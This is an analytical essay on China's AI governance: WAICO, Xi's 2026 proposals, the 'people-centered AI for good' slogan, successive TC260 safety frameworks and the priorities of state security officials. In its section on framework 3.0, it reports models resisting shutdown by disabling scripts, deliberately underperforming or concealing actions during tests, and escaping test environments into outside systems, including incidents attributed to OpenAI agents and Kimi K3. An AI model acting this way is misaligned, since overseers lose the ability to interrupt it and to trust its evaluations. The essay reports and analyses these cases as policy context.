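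The founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The African and Asian members include Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Cameroon. Brazil and Indonesia had already endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and joining the new organization has not meant leaving that process. Eight more countries signed at the end of July. CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) lists them as Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica.

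Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November. WAICO had 38 founding members by then, and China was the first to ratify, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). WAICO was still preparing to become fully operational.

Its planned work is mostly about access. Yicai's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), which relays a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, lists three priorities:

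- Members will cooperate on capacity-building, meaning training, joint research and better access to AI technology and services.
- WAICO will match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and will encourage joint industrial and open-source projects.
- Members will defend the UN Charter and help carry out the UN's existing goals for development and digital cooperation.

Safety is not one of the three, although the founding agreement lists it among WAICO's general aims. The agreement covers the organisation's functions, structure, membership and decision-making. Neither the foreign ministry nor CCTV mentioned any power to inspect laboratories, set limits or punish members when describing it. CCTV gave an assurance that membership will not place "unnecessary" constraints on any country's AI development. If members decide for themselves which constraints are necessary, WAICO could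 host a discussion of red lines but could hardly enforce such limits.

### What China is offering

On the day of Xi's speech the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, issued an AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan with other departments. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China’s Global South AI push* (2026) observes that the plan does not name WAICO but is "unmistakably the new body's to-do list". ("Global South" is a common name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.)

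The plan has eight parts, which Yicai's *国家发改委发布人工智能合作发展行动计划* (2026) prints in full. China proposes to share data sets in many languages, provide affordable computing services to developing countries and help them adapt open-source models to local needs. Other parts cover industry, training, technical standards and ethics. The seventh, on safety, describes cooperation on sharing warnings about cyber threats, handling emergencies, preventing misuse and making AI more transparent. It does not mention loss of control, though Xi did on the same day. The plan contains no budget or quantities, so outsiders will find it hard to tell later whether China carried it out.

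Xi's own promises are easier to check. Over five years, China will provide 5,000 places on training courses and seminars for people from developing countries. It will also set up AI application centres with six regional groups, including ASEAN, the African Union and the Arab League, and give 30 countries access to MAZU, an AI weather-warning system. The training offer is modest, at about eight places per country each year if spread evenly over some 130 developing countries. MAZU may matter more, since a working storm warning can save lives even in a country with no AI industry.

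The Cyberspace Administration of China added a ten-point initiative on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision (Beijing News, *智能体互信互联互操作全球合作倡议*, 2026). The regulator wants common standards so that agents from different countries can identify one another and work together. It asks for money, tools and training for developing countries. It also asks governments to respect one another's models of governance and to avoid "one-way export", presumably of Western rules and values.

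This initiative is the only one of these Chinese proposals that contains the words "red line". It says that agents working together must never cross "the red line of human dignity", but the regulator does not say what would cross it. In the opening point, the regulator urges countries to fund research that takes groups of agents from "controllable interaction" to "autonomous collaboration". Many supporters of the frontier norm would regard that as a step towards the danger they want to prevent. CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026) points out that the initiative is not binding.

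### A fair claim, or a useful one

One reason to take these proposals at face value is that most of the countries they address had no part in drafting the frontier norm, which is a fair complaint by Wiener's test of legitimacy. These countries have also made the complaint themselves. When the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries. Pan (2025), in *联合国大会通过决议设立全球人工智能治理新机制*, reports that the Iraqi delegate asked for fair access to AI, respect for sovereignty and a full role for developing countries in shaping the rules.

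Richer countries have conceded much of this. The General Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI capacity-building by consensus in 2024, with no government insisting on a vote. At the launch of WAICO, Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

The claim to an equal right to develop AI is strongest for countries that have little AI, and China is no longer one of them. Ethiopia can invoke the right to seek technology it lacks, whereas China would be invoking it to refuse limits on technology it already has. A developing country can therefore be right to ask for computing power and training, but that does not justify exempting Chinese laboratories from a rule on frontier AI.

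The less charitable reading is that China is seeking influence and markets. Schaefer sees WAICO as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to move developing countries onto Chinese models and infrastructure. She thinks the offer is more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts at technology governance, because many of these countries cannot afford frontier American models and are wary of institutions they did not build. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng and Chan that WAICO could be China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led scheme for AI supply chains whose members include Japan, Britain and India. An Asian diplomat quoted in the Reuters report that TNW used said that China "portrays itself" as speaking up for countries left behind in the AI race.

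In the DigiChina forum, Johanna Costigan doubts that China would put its promises of diversity and equality ahead of its political preferences. She gives the example of Taiwan, which is building its own language model from local data, in traditional characters and minority languages, to depend less on Chinese technology. Xi praised this kind of cultural independence in his speech, but Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's project.

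The two readings are compatible. A government can give useful help and win customers by doing so, as the United States and European countries have done for decades with foreign aid. Much of the obvious evidence therefore cannot help choose between the readings, since more signatures for WAICO, full training courses and working weather systems would be consistent with either generous or self-interested motives.

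China would give stronger evidence of its motives if it accepted limits on its own AI developers. It could, for example, agree to a WAICO rule that they report serious incidents to other members, or let outside experts test its most capable models. In the three main texts, it has accepted no safety duty that another government could check. So far, the record is consistent with the suspicion that China uses the sovereignty and development framing to avoid such limits, and also with a sincere belief that each state should regulate its own laboratories. These explanations will be hard to distinguish until other major powers offer to accept the same duty.

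How WAICO makes decisions should also show whether its members have gained the voice that China says they deserve. They have if Brazil and Indonesia can pass a proposal that China dislikes, but if China controls the budget, the staff and the agenda, the main change for members is which country drafts the rules.

China's help may make its partners more independent or more dependent. The World Internet Conference (2026), a Chinese-led body, says the aim is for partners to "leapfrog from technology importers to independent innovators". By the early 2030s, it should be clear whether they build and run their own systems, and whether the computing services they receive work with models from other countries. Safety testing is a sharper test of their independence. In its 2025 plan, China proposed platforms on which countries would recognise one another's safety assessments. Members that learn to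 examine models themselves, and can turn down a Chinese one, will have gained real capacity. If members simply accept Chinese results, the system would be closer to a way of selling Chinese models.

In July 2026, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute cited media reports that China might restrict access to some of its open-source models. She could not tell whether the motive was a real worry about AI escaping control or a fear of losing know-how. If China withholds advanced models on security grounds, it will have to explain to the other members of WAICO why this is not "overstretching".

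## The phrase "people-centered AI for good"

Chinese officials sum up their approach to AI in two four-character phrases. *Yiren weiben* (以人为本) literally means "take people as the root", and official translators render it as "people-centered", "people-oriented" or "putting people first". *Zhineng xiangshan* (智能向善) means "intelligence directed towards good", or "AI for good" in official English. Both phrases appear in quotation marks, as set expressions, in the Chinese text of the 2023 Initiative.

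The second phrase is less fixed than the first. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, the bilingual edition of the Shanghai speech, Xi (2026) used *xiangshang xiangshan* (向上向善), "upward and towards good", which the translators translated as "for the positive and for good".

### An old phrase and a new one

Cheng and Jia, in *The Historical Transformation and Contemporary Interpretation of People-Oriented Culture*, trace *yiren weiben* to the *Guanzi*, a book named after a seventh-century BC minister of the state of Qi. The book advises rulers to begin by taking people as the root, because a state is firm when its root is in order. In practice this meant enriching the people before governing them. Mencius later ranked the people above the sovereign, and Cheng and Jia read him as giving them a right to overthrow a bad ruler. They call the tradition a "cultural gene" of the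 Chinese nation and say the Communist Party has absorbed and improved it.

That lineage is somewhat oversimplified. Much of the tradition concerns *min* (民), the common people as opposed to their rulers, while the modern phrase uses *ren* (人), human beings in general. Li Cunshan's *“人本”与“民本”* (2005) treats the two ideas as related but distinct. The difference matters for AI because an official can promise to put humans above machines without promising the common people any say over their rulers.

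The modern slogan dates from 2003. China Daily's *Key Theories* (2010) connects it with a tour of Guangdong by Hu Jintao, then the Party's new leader, in April 2003 during the SARS epidemic. Hu and his allies wanted to correct a fixation on economic growth. According to an analysis from the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, they complained that this fixation encouraged false statistics and dubious construction projects and neglected people in the hinterland. A Party congress formally adopted Hu's doctrine in October 2007, according to China Daily's *Scientific Outlook on Development* (2008). The phrase therefore began as a criticism of growth for its own sake, although development remained the Party's top priority.

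Chinese scholars disagreed about what "people-centered" (以人为本) meant, though foreigners often treat the collective reading as simply the Chinese one. Xu Chun (2004), in *以人为本与人类中心主义辨析*, counted human dignity, equal rights and individuality among its elements. Han Qingxiang and Lei Ming (2004), writing from the Central Party School in *全面深入理解“以人为本”*, insisted that it was more than Western humanism and also an idea about how to govern. Some jurists took it to mean that people's rights are the root. Zhang Ligang, a lecturer at a police college in Shandong, attacked this reading in 2011, arguing that putting individual rights first suited nineteenth-century capitalism and overlooked how poverty limits a person's choices.

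"AI for good" is much younger and resembles a corporate slogan. In 2017 the research arm of Tencent, the company behind WeChat, began to promote *keji xiangshan* (科技向善), "technology directed towards good". Tencent Research Institute's *Tech for Good* defines this as benefiting most people and preventing misuse. In *Use of technology must be responsible, benefit the people* (2019), Seng Yee Lau, a Tencent executive, recounts applying the idea to AI at a summit in Dubai in spring 2019. Chen (2019) reported that a few days after the summit Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, said he hoped the slogan would become the company's vision and mission. Tencent's *Value for Users, Tech for Good* (2019) announced that November that it had. The company had also linked the slogan to a classical source. In its social responsibility report for 2018, one executive's letter is headed "the highest good is like water",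 a line from Laozi that shares only the word *shan*, "good", with the slogan.

The Chinese state combined the two phrases later. A government committee wrote *yiren weiben* into its AI ethics norms in September 2021. By August 2022, two Tsinghua University scholars were already using both phrases. Their article, *Building “AI for Good” Community with Shared Future* (Zhu and Chen, 2022), connects them with China's part in UNESCO and G20 texts. That November, the foreign ministry submitted a position paper on AI ethics to a UN weapons conference, and *Paper calls for ethical governance of artificial intelligence* (Wang, 2022) reported its support for the people-oriented principle. These dates are consistent with the state borrowing from Tencent, but they do not prove it.

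### Benefit as the measure

The phrase lets Chinese officials fit foreign safety language into their own position. The 2023 Initiative from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs makes human well-being the goal of AI development, and security and respect for people's interests its premise, so safety is one condition of benefit. An AI system that people cannot control can hardly be relied on to serve them, so a diplomat can accept a British warning about such systems without conceding any new principle. In an article for The Times nine days after the Bletchley summit ended, China's ambassador in London linked "people-centered AI" to strict risk controls, according to the ministry's summary, *Chinese Ambassador to the UK Zheng Zeguang Publishes an Article* (2023).

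Supporters of a red line want some systems banned whatever good they might do. But if AI is judged by its benefits, a ban also does harm, for example to patients and farmers who go without a useful system, and someone has to weigh that harm against the danger. An official could use the phrase to argue for stopping a dangerous model or, just as easily, against a pause. In a People's Daily commentary published three days before Xi's speech, Huan Yu Ping (2026), a pen name, argued for sharing the benefits of AI more fairly among countries, which is an argument for using more AI in more countries.

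The state does the weighing. At a science conference in Beijing on 8 July 2026, Xi wanted technology to "benefit the people" (*zaofu renmin*, 造福人民). In Shanghai nine days later, with foreign delegations present, he used nearly the same words but wanted AI to benefit humanity (*zaofu renlei*, 造福人类). *Renmin* is the Party's word for the people it claims to represent. So at home, the Party speaks for the people AI should benefit, and the formula includes no separate way for them to object.

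### Compared with "human-centric"

Western governments also put humans at the centre. *An overview of research on human-centered design* (2023) quotes the main passages from the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which a group of experts wrote for the European Commission in 2019. They are close enough to the Chinese clause to set beside it:

| | China, 2023 Initiative | EU, 2019 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
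| Goal | "increasing the wellbeing of humanity" | "improving human well-being and freedom" |
| Condition | "ensuring social security and respecting the rights and interests of humanity" | "ensuring that respect for fundamental rights is paramount" |

The goals differ by one word, "freedom". (The Chinese original also has "common" before "well-being", which the translators dropped.) The conditions differ more than the English suggests. "Social security" translates *shehui anquan* (社会安全), which means the safety or security of society, not pensions, and it comes before rights. Those rights belong to humanity as a whole and are paired with "interests", whereas in the European text fundamental rights belong to each person and take priority over other considerations.

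*Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021) found the same pattern when it compared the European guidelines with eight principles from a Chinese government committee. It concludes that the European principles set limits while the Chinese ones set a direction. On fairness, the European guidelines name groups at risk of discrimination, by gender, ethnicity or disability, while the Chinese principles aim to upgrade all industries, narrow regional gaps and prevent data monopolies. The European guidelines also say AI "must" be fair, while the Chinese principles ask developers to remove prejudice as far as possible. Both promise privacy, but only the European guidelines cover intrusion by the state.

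They attribute this to Confucian "rule for the people" on one side and the Enlightenment on the other, but their own evidence makes that explanation look too simple. They report that trust in government is low in Japan, which has a similar Confucian heritage. China also regulates disinformation more strictly than Europe does, so its government has no cultural aversion to banning what it regards as disorder.

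The contrast between collective and individual values is also easy to exaggerate. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) describes Chinese AI ethics as placing collective well-being above individual autonomy, yet the same 2023 Initiative lists democracy and freedom among humanity's common values, and the European guidelines mention "the common good". In 2019 the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, tied "human-centred values" to the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. A month later the G20, which includes China, welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's. China also accepted the word "human-centric" at Bletchley. The two traditions differ mainly in how they rank these values and in who can enforce that ranking. Europeans can take their own governments to court over fundamental rights, whereas *yiren weiben* gives nobody a claim against the state.

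### Whose control

Chinese texts differ on who should exercise "human control" over AI. *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), from the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee, assigns it first to users, who should be able to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction at any time and shut a system down. The same article ties *yiren weiben* to respect for human rights and to "priority to the public interest", but doesn't explain what happens when a user's wishes conflict with the public interest. Two years later, the foreign ministry assigned control to developers.

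A July 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, widens the idea again. *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever remain a tool of humans") was published under the pen name Wen Ping (2026) two days before Xi's speech. Wen Ping fears that people will stop judging for themselves and submit to whatever an algorithm produces, that work will shrink to labelling data, and that nobody will be able to tell real images from fake ones. Worse, AI could decide who receives information, resources and opportunities while the public can neither understand nor question it. People would then be "data nodes" and society a testing ground for optimisation.

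Wen Ping blames a habit of treating algorithms, data and computing power as the standard for decisions. Wen's answer draws partly on Marx, for whom machines extend human powers and should not dominate their makers, and partly on the Chinese classics. The *Book of Changes* distinguishes the Way from the implement, which should serve it. Confucius said that a gentleman is not a vessel, meaning that a person should not be limited to one function as a tool is. In practice, Wen proposes laws on data, algorithmic decisions and model evaluation; ethics reviews from research to deployment; penalties for companies that abuse the technology; and better public understanding of AI.

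In the DigiChina forum, Rebecca Arcesati discusses an essay she does not name, almost certainly this one. She writes that, taken at face value, it suggests the Party is leaning towards a wider definition of human control, which includes preserving human judgement, subjectivity and power. She contrasts this with Western safety debates about existential risk from superintelligence, and doubts that China's leaders yet share the international safety community's concern about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

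Her reading fits the text, since Wen Ping does not discuss models that deceive their testers, copy themselves or resist being shut down. But some Western safety researchers also fear that people will hand over decisions bit by bit until they no longer run their own societies, which they call "gradual disempowerment", so the contrast with the West is less sharp than it looks. One pseudonymous essay, even in that journal, is weak evidence of policy, but it does show that a Party writer can express a serious worry about AI without using the idea of a frontier model.

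The wider definition is stricter than the frontier norm in some respects and looser in others, so a rule based on one would miss some losses of control that the other covers. Suppose a city scores its residents with an algorithm that officials can switch off at any moment. An engineer would count the system as under human control, but the residents, who cannot see how it works or challenge their scores, have lost the control that Wen Ping wants to preserve. Now suppose an experimental model copies itself out of a laboratory before anyone has used it. The engineers have lost control completely, although no member of the public has surrendered any judgement.

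Wen Ping's remedies also fail to single out the government's own use of algorithms, although they give duties to companies, platforms and developers. This omission matters because the state would protect people's judgement from technology companies, but nobody would be responsible for protecting it from the state.

### How Chinese the formula is, and whether it forbids anything

Chinese state media present the phrase as a national contribution. Global Times' *Facing the questions of the AI era* (2026) calls it "Chinese wisdom" and contrasts it with the West's industrial revolutions, which brought colonial plunder and world wars along with wealth.

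"People-centered" is more distinctively Chinese than "AI for good". Its wording is ancient, Chinese officials have used it for more than twenty years, and readers in China recognise it as a statement about good government. "AI for good" was international from early on. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency then led by the Chinese official Houlin Zhao, held its first AI for Good summit in Geneva in 2017, the year Tencent's programme began. The Chinese title of the UN advisory body's 2024 report on governing AI also includes *zaofu renlei*, "benefit humanity", the same words Xi used in Shanghai. Even Wen Ping's attack on "Western instrumental rationalism" has Western roots, since German philosophers were making that criticism in the 1940s and Marx was himself a Western thinker.

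A norm can have mixed origins and still be local, and on Acharya's account this is normal. Early Southeast Asian kings, for example, did not invent the idea of the universal sovereign. "People-centered AI for good" is distinctive because it attaches a UN-style phrase about good uses to a Party principle about whom government is for.

There is little sign that anyone has used the formula to forbid something. Fung and Etienne found that the earlier Chinese principles left little room for constraining rules, apart from a stern warning against the illegal use of personal data. The 2021 norms came with no penalties or means of enforcement. The 2022 position paper rules out unlawful uses of AI, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022). In 2023, China used its "AI for good" clause to ask countries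 to stop terrorists and organised criminals from misusing AI, which no government would oppose.

The closest approach to a prohibition came a few days after Xi's speech, when the academic Zhu Konglin told People's Daily (2026) that AI must always serve people and never dominate them. Zhu called this a "value red line" (*jiazhi hongxian*, 价值红线), but it is only a principle, because Zhu did not say what a developer would have to do to cross it. If a model that nobody can shut down can never be people-centered, a regulator could ban it on that ground and cite Hu Jintao and the *Guanzi*, but someone would first have to specify which models count and how to test them. Wen Ping similarly argues that the older phrase "technology for good" remains a slogan without institutions to constrain the technology.

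## State security and the arrival of "loss of control" in Chinese rules

Zhu's "value red line" would need a state body to enforce it, and the Chinese bodies best placed to do so work mostly on *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". Official translators render network *anquan* as "cybersecurity" in the name of TC260, the standards committee, but they translate *anquan* as "safety" in the title of its main AI document, the *AI Safety Governance Framework*. The same word appears in the name of the Ministry of State Security. In version 3.0 of the framework (2026), *anquan* covers a model's built-in safeguards, a reliable supply of chips and the protection of the state.

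Chinese writers can tell these meanings apart by adding another word, as in "political *anquan*" or "supply-chain *anquan*". English speakers have two words and still blur them. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. The Chinese word matters more for how the government divides its work. An agency responsible for *anquan* can claim authority over a chatbot that mocks the Party, a leaked database and a model that will not shut down. The Cyberspace Administration, which polices online content, also supervises the committee that writes the AI safety frameworks. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), a newsletter from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argues that this overlap makes frontier risk, public safety and regime security harder to separate in China than in American policy debates.

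### From a future scenario to reported incidents

TC260 has issued a version of its framework every September since 2024, during the regulator's annual cybersecurity week. Each version classifies AI risks, pairs them with countermeasures and gives advice to developers and users.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists loss of control last among its "ethical risks", after discrimination and disruption of the social order. It says that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. It proposes little against this. Its measures for ethical risks are to filter training data and check outputs for discrimination, and to put emergency controls on AI in government, infrastructure and other sensitive areas.

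A separate recommendation came closer to the frontier norm. The drafters wanted to register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" had passed a threshold, and to require safety protection for them from design to maintenance. But they did not specify the threshold, and they wanted the same treatment for AI used in certain industries, however capable it was.

The drafters developed the scenario further in version 2.0. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, notes that they now imagined a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before AI began to seek power. They also made "preventing loss of control" one of the framework's principles. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the proposed remedies, which are for humans to keep the final decision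 at critical stages and for developers to consider circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The drafters also worried that terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote a commentary on the framework, considered the attention to existential risks one of its most important changes.

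TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. According to the official announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the drafters included a research centre of the Cyberspace Administration. They no longer treat loss of control as purely hypothetical. In the preface they write that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models optimise and recursively improve themselves, and they call for vigilance about whether its speed and direction will escape human foresight and control.

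They also list some of the most worrying behaviour near the beginning, among the flaws of models themselves. To complete a task, they write, a model may seize system permissions and outside resources, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. They give examples from industry reports:

- Some models kept working after an order to stop, by altering or disabling the shutdown script.
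- Some models recognised a test and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better verdict.
- Some models broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores.

The last example probably refers to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, though the drafters name no companies. They conclude that such behaviour raises doubts about whether people can interrupt a model and whether safety tests can be trusted.

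| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Possible future event | Possible future event, perhaps after a sudden leap in intelligence | Future danger, with early signs in reported incidents |
| Place in the framework | Last of the ethical risks | Also a governing principle | Also a governing principle, with related behaviour listed as a flaw of models |
| Main response | Emergency controls in sensitive sectors | Circuit breakers and human final decisions | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response, plus an appendix on AI agents |
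| Singling out riskier systems | Register those above an unspecified threshold or in certain industries | Grade by intelligence, use and scale | Grade by intelligence, use and scale |
| Legally binding | No | No | No |

Two other passages in version 3.0 bear on an international red line. The first includes threats to "human survival and development" among the risks that call for prompt action, whereas version 1.0 mentioned only national security, the public interest and individual rights. The second proposes studying "consensus guidelines" for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, which leaves room for talks on a red line but falls far short of agreeing on a ban.

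The drafters call innovation the "first priority" and risk prevention the "starting point" and ultimate goal in the same sentence, so officials who want to promote AI and those who want to restrain it can both quote the framework. The drafters used a similar pair of phrases in 2024.

Versions 1.0 and 3.0 also list foreign export controls as a safety risk, on the grounds that certain countries use them to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. Both versions classify this as an "inherent" risk of AI, so 3.0 puts a foreign ban on chip sales in the same category as a model that refuses to shut down. The word *anquan* covers both, as it does in Xi's Shanghai speech. Treating them alike would complicate any agreement based on the Chinese list, because the United States regards its export controls as protection against dangerous uses of AI.

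### Grading the risks

SESEC, a European standards project in China, notes in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that TC260 introduced its risk grades in version 2.0. The grading principles have their own appendix in both 2.0 and 3.0. A system's grade depends on how intelligent it is, what people use it for and how widely they use it.

Only the first of these factors is about the model's capabilities. An extremely capable model that a company has trained but not yet released has no application and no users, so it could score low on the other two. Supporters of the frontier norm worry about exactly such models, so it matters a great deal whether a high level of intelligence alone is enough to put a system in the top grade.

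The committee wants industry regulators to adapt the grades to their own fields. This should work well for medical or financial AI, but a general-purpose model does not belong to any one industry before its release. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard.

### Xi's warning and the minister's list

In July 2026, Xi spoke in Shanghai of the need to prevent loss of control over AI. This was apparently his first public warning about it, nearly two years after TC260 had described the scenario. He also called for close attention to AI's "intrinsic" and "derivative" risks, terms that TC260 uses to classify risks. The overlap suggests that his speechwriters drew on the committee's work, or at least shared its vocabulary.

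Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, set out quite different priorities on 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released version 3.0. He published his essay in a magazine affiliated with the Cyberspace Administration, the regulator that also guided the framework. The translation by Cowhig (2026), in *2026*, shows that Chen began with Xi's instructions, which make innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement". He then named six risks. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, lists them in this order:

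1. **Political security.** Hostile forces use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply and stir up conflict.
2. **Cyberattacks.** American models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber make it much easier to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, including China's critical infrastructure.
3. **Espionage and leaks.** Foreign intelligence agencies use AI to gather Chinese data, while careless users in China put sensitive information into foreign AI products.
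4. **Monopoly.** Some countries restrict technology in the name of national security and so hold back others.
5. **Social governance.** Biased or opaque algorithms, misuse of personal data and unclear responsibility create problems faster than the law can deal with them.
6. **War.** AI is moving from a supporting part on the battlefield to a central one.

The list does not include AI that escapes human control. The second risk covers the most advanced models, but as tools that people could use against China. To show how far AI has already spread, Chen notes that Chinese AI products had more than 500 million users by June 2026. This spread is relevant to the minister's concern about rumours, because any user could write or read them.

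Lee reports that Chen warned of unrest if a convincing fake of a senior leader spread quickly. Chen proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology, but not slowing AI development. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column, likewise describes Beijing's more immediate fear as people using AI to tear society apart.

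Chen's omission is only moderate evidence of what the leadership thinks, because his ministry catches spies and protects the Party from its enemies, and he naturally wrote about those threats. But it shows that a very senior security official could write at length about the dangers of AI, two months after Xi's speech, without including loss of control.

A stronger statement appeared in mid-November in *Qiushi*, the Party journal that had published Wen Ping's essay in July. The article warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post cautions that some readers may take it as the journal's own view, and that the article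 did not call for slowing down. The article is still much closer to the fears behind the frontier norm than Wen Ping's worry that people would surrender their judgement to algorithms.

### What a developer has to do

The Cyberspace Administration enforces compulsory content rules for Chinese companies and oversees algorithm filings, security assessments and the labelling of synthetic media. Sheehan and Singer describe control of politically sensitive content as the "core driver" of China's binding AI regulations up to late 2025, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. Lee thinks Chinese developers usually worry more about breaking these rules, which could jeopardise their future business, than about their models reaching a dangerous level of capability.

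The guidance on dangerous capabilities is mostly voluntary, and none of the three frameworks is law. But voluntary guidance can carry more weight in China than it does elsewhere. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a professor of AI law, says that version 3.0 is not mandatory but that regulators may follow it when they supervise companies. A developer that ignores it therefore takes a risk that is hard to measure.

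A May 2026 policy on AI agents is more specific. The Cyberspace Administration issued it jointly with the economic planning agency and the industry ministry, according to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. Developers are to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The agencies also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, which brings the term into ordinary product policy. Here it probably covers an agent that deletes the wrong files as well as one that evades its developers.

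Suppose a company discovers two faults just before a launch. Its chatbot sometimes produces forbidden jokes about Party leaders and sometimes disables its own shutdown script. The company faces more legal pressure to fix the jokes, which could breach binding rules, than the shutdown problem, for which the framework and the agent policy mainly provide advice and general duties. It may well fix both, since customers also dislike software that won't shut down.

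Testing could narrow this gap. In July, the journalist Richard Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a research centre under the industry ministry was recruiting companies and experts to build a benchmark, or standard set of tests. It is meant to cover 31 risks and six qualities: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The designers plan to combine automated stress tests with human oversight, partly to catch invented facts, data leaks and "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

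These tests are useful, but none of the six headings is devoted to dangerous capabilities. A model could be fair, private and accurate in ordinary use and still be able to help someone make a biological weapon. "Value alignment" might cover deception or resistance to shutdown, or it might mean agreement with officially approved values. The 31 risks will show which meaning the ministry intends.

A benchmark also has little effect unless someone has to pass it. In September, two months after the ministry's notice, Wang Zhiwei of the Cyberspace Administration's technical centre said that China urgently needed regular expert testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors and weak safeguards. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state radio report, also quotes Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, who proposed that companies should assess themselves, outside bodies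 should verify the results, and regulators should carry out spot checks.

Reuters described the existing standards as *allowing* developers to commission outside assessments. A red line would at least have to require testing before release and specify which results would block the release. China may move in that direction, since a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting in August that the country was speeding up research on broader AI legislation.

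### Security agencies as enforcers

Some evidence suggests that China's security apparatus could help enforce rules on frontier risk. Chinese developers already file algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration and undergo its assessments, so the regulator could add a test for dangerous capabilities to an existing process. It also turns guidance into rules fairly quickly. TC260 drafted a plan for detailed standards only four months after version 1.0, and standards on labelling AI-generated content were in effect by October 2025. Sheehan and Singer expect this process to be much faster than in the United States, where the national standards agency's comparable framework is also voluntary.

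The Party also has its own reasons to fear an uncontrollable model. As Sheehan and Singer observe, AI that escapes human control also escapes the Party's control. Officials can therefore want a model to obey a shutdown order without sharing the worldview of Western safety researchers.

Confidence in state power could have the opposite effect, however. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times, describes an imagined Chinese response to a rogue AI in which officials pull the plug, black out the internet and round up those responsible. This might work if officials noticed in time and the model ran only on machines they could reach. Version 3.0 gives reason to doubt both conditions, because it describes models that conceal their actions and break into outside systems. The problem affects Chinese models as well as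 American ones. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the limits of a British government test environment.

Lee doubts that such models are the security agencies' main concern. In the newsletter's account, Americans argue about safety versus speed, while the main Chinese tension is between control and speed. The Party wants people to adopt AI quickly but fears losing control of information, data and social order as a result. The government aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The Ministry of State Security and the Cyberspace Administration favour control, while the planning agency and the industry ministry favour speed. People who focus on frontier risk, including scientists with their own risk frameworks, appear to have much less authority than either side.

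This explains Chen Yixin's essay well, and also why labelling, which helps the state trace and manage information, became compulsory before any comparable rule on loss of control. But Lee acknowledges that the division between agencies is loose. The industry ministry, which supposedly favours speed, is building the safety benchmark, and agencies from both sides signed the agent policy. Control and safety can also require the same things, because a model that deceives its evaluators is a problem for censors as well as engineers.

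Content risks and loss-of-control risks compete for officials' attention. A fake video of a leader is visible within minutes, and an official who fails to stop it can expect blame, while a hidden capability may cause no trouble for years. Agencies responsible for public order will therefore tend to focus on content, even if they accept the warnings in version 3.0.

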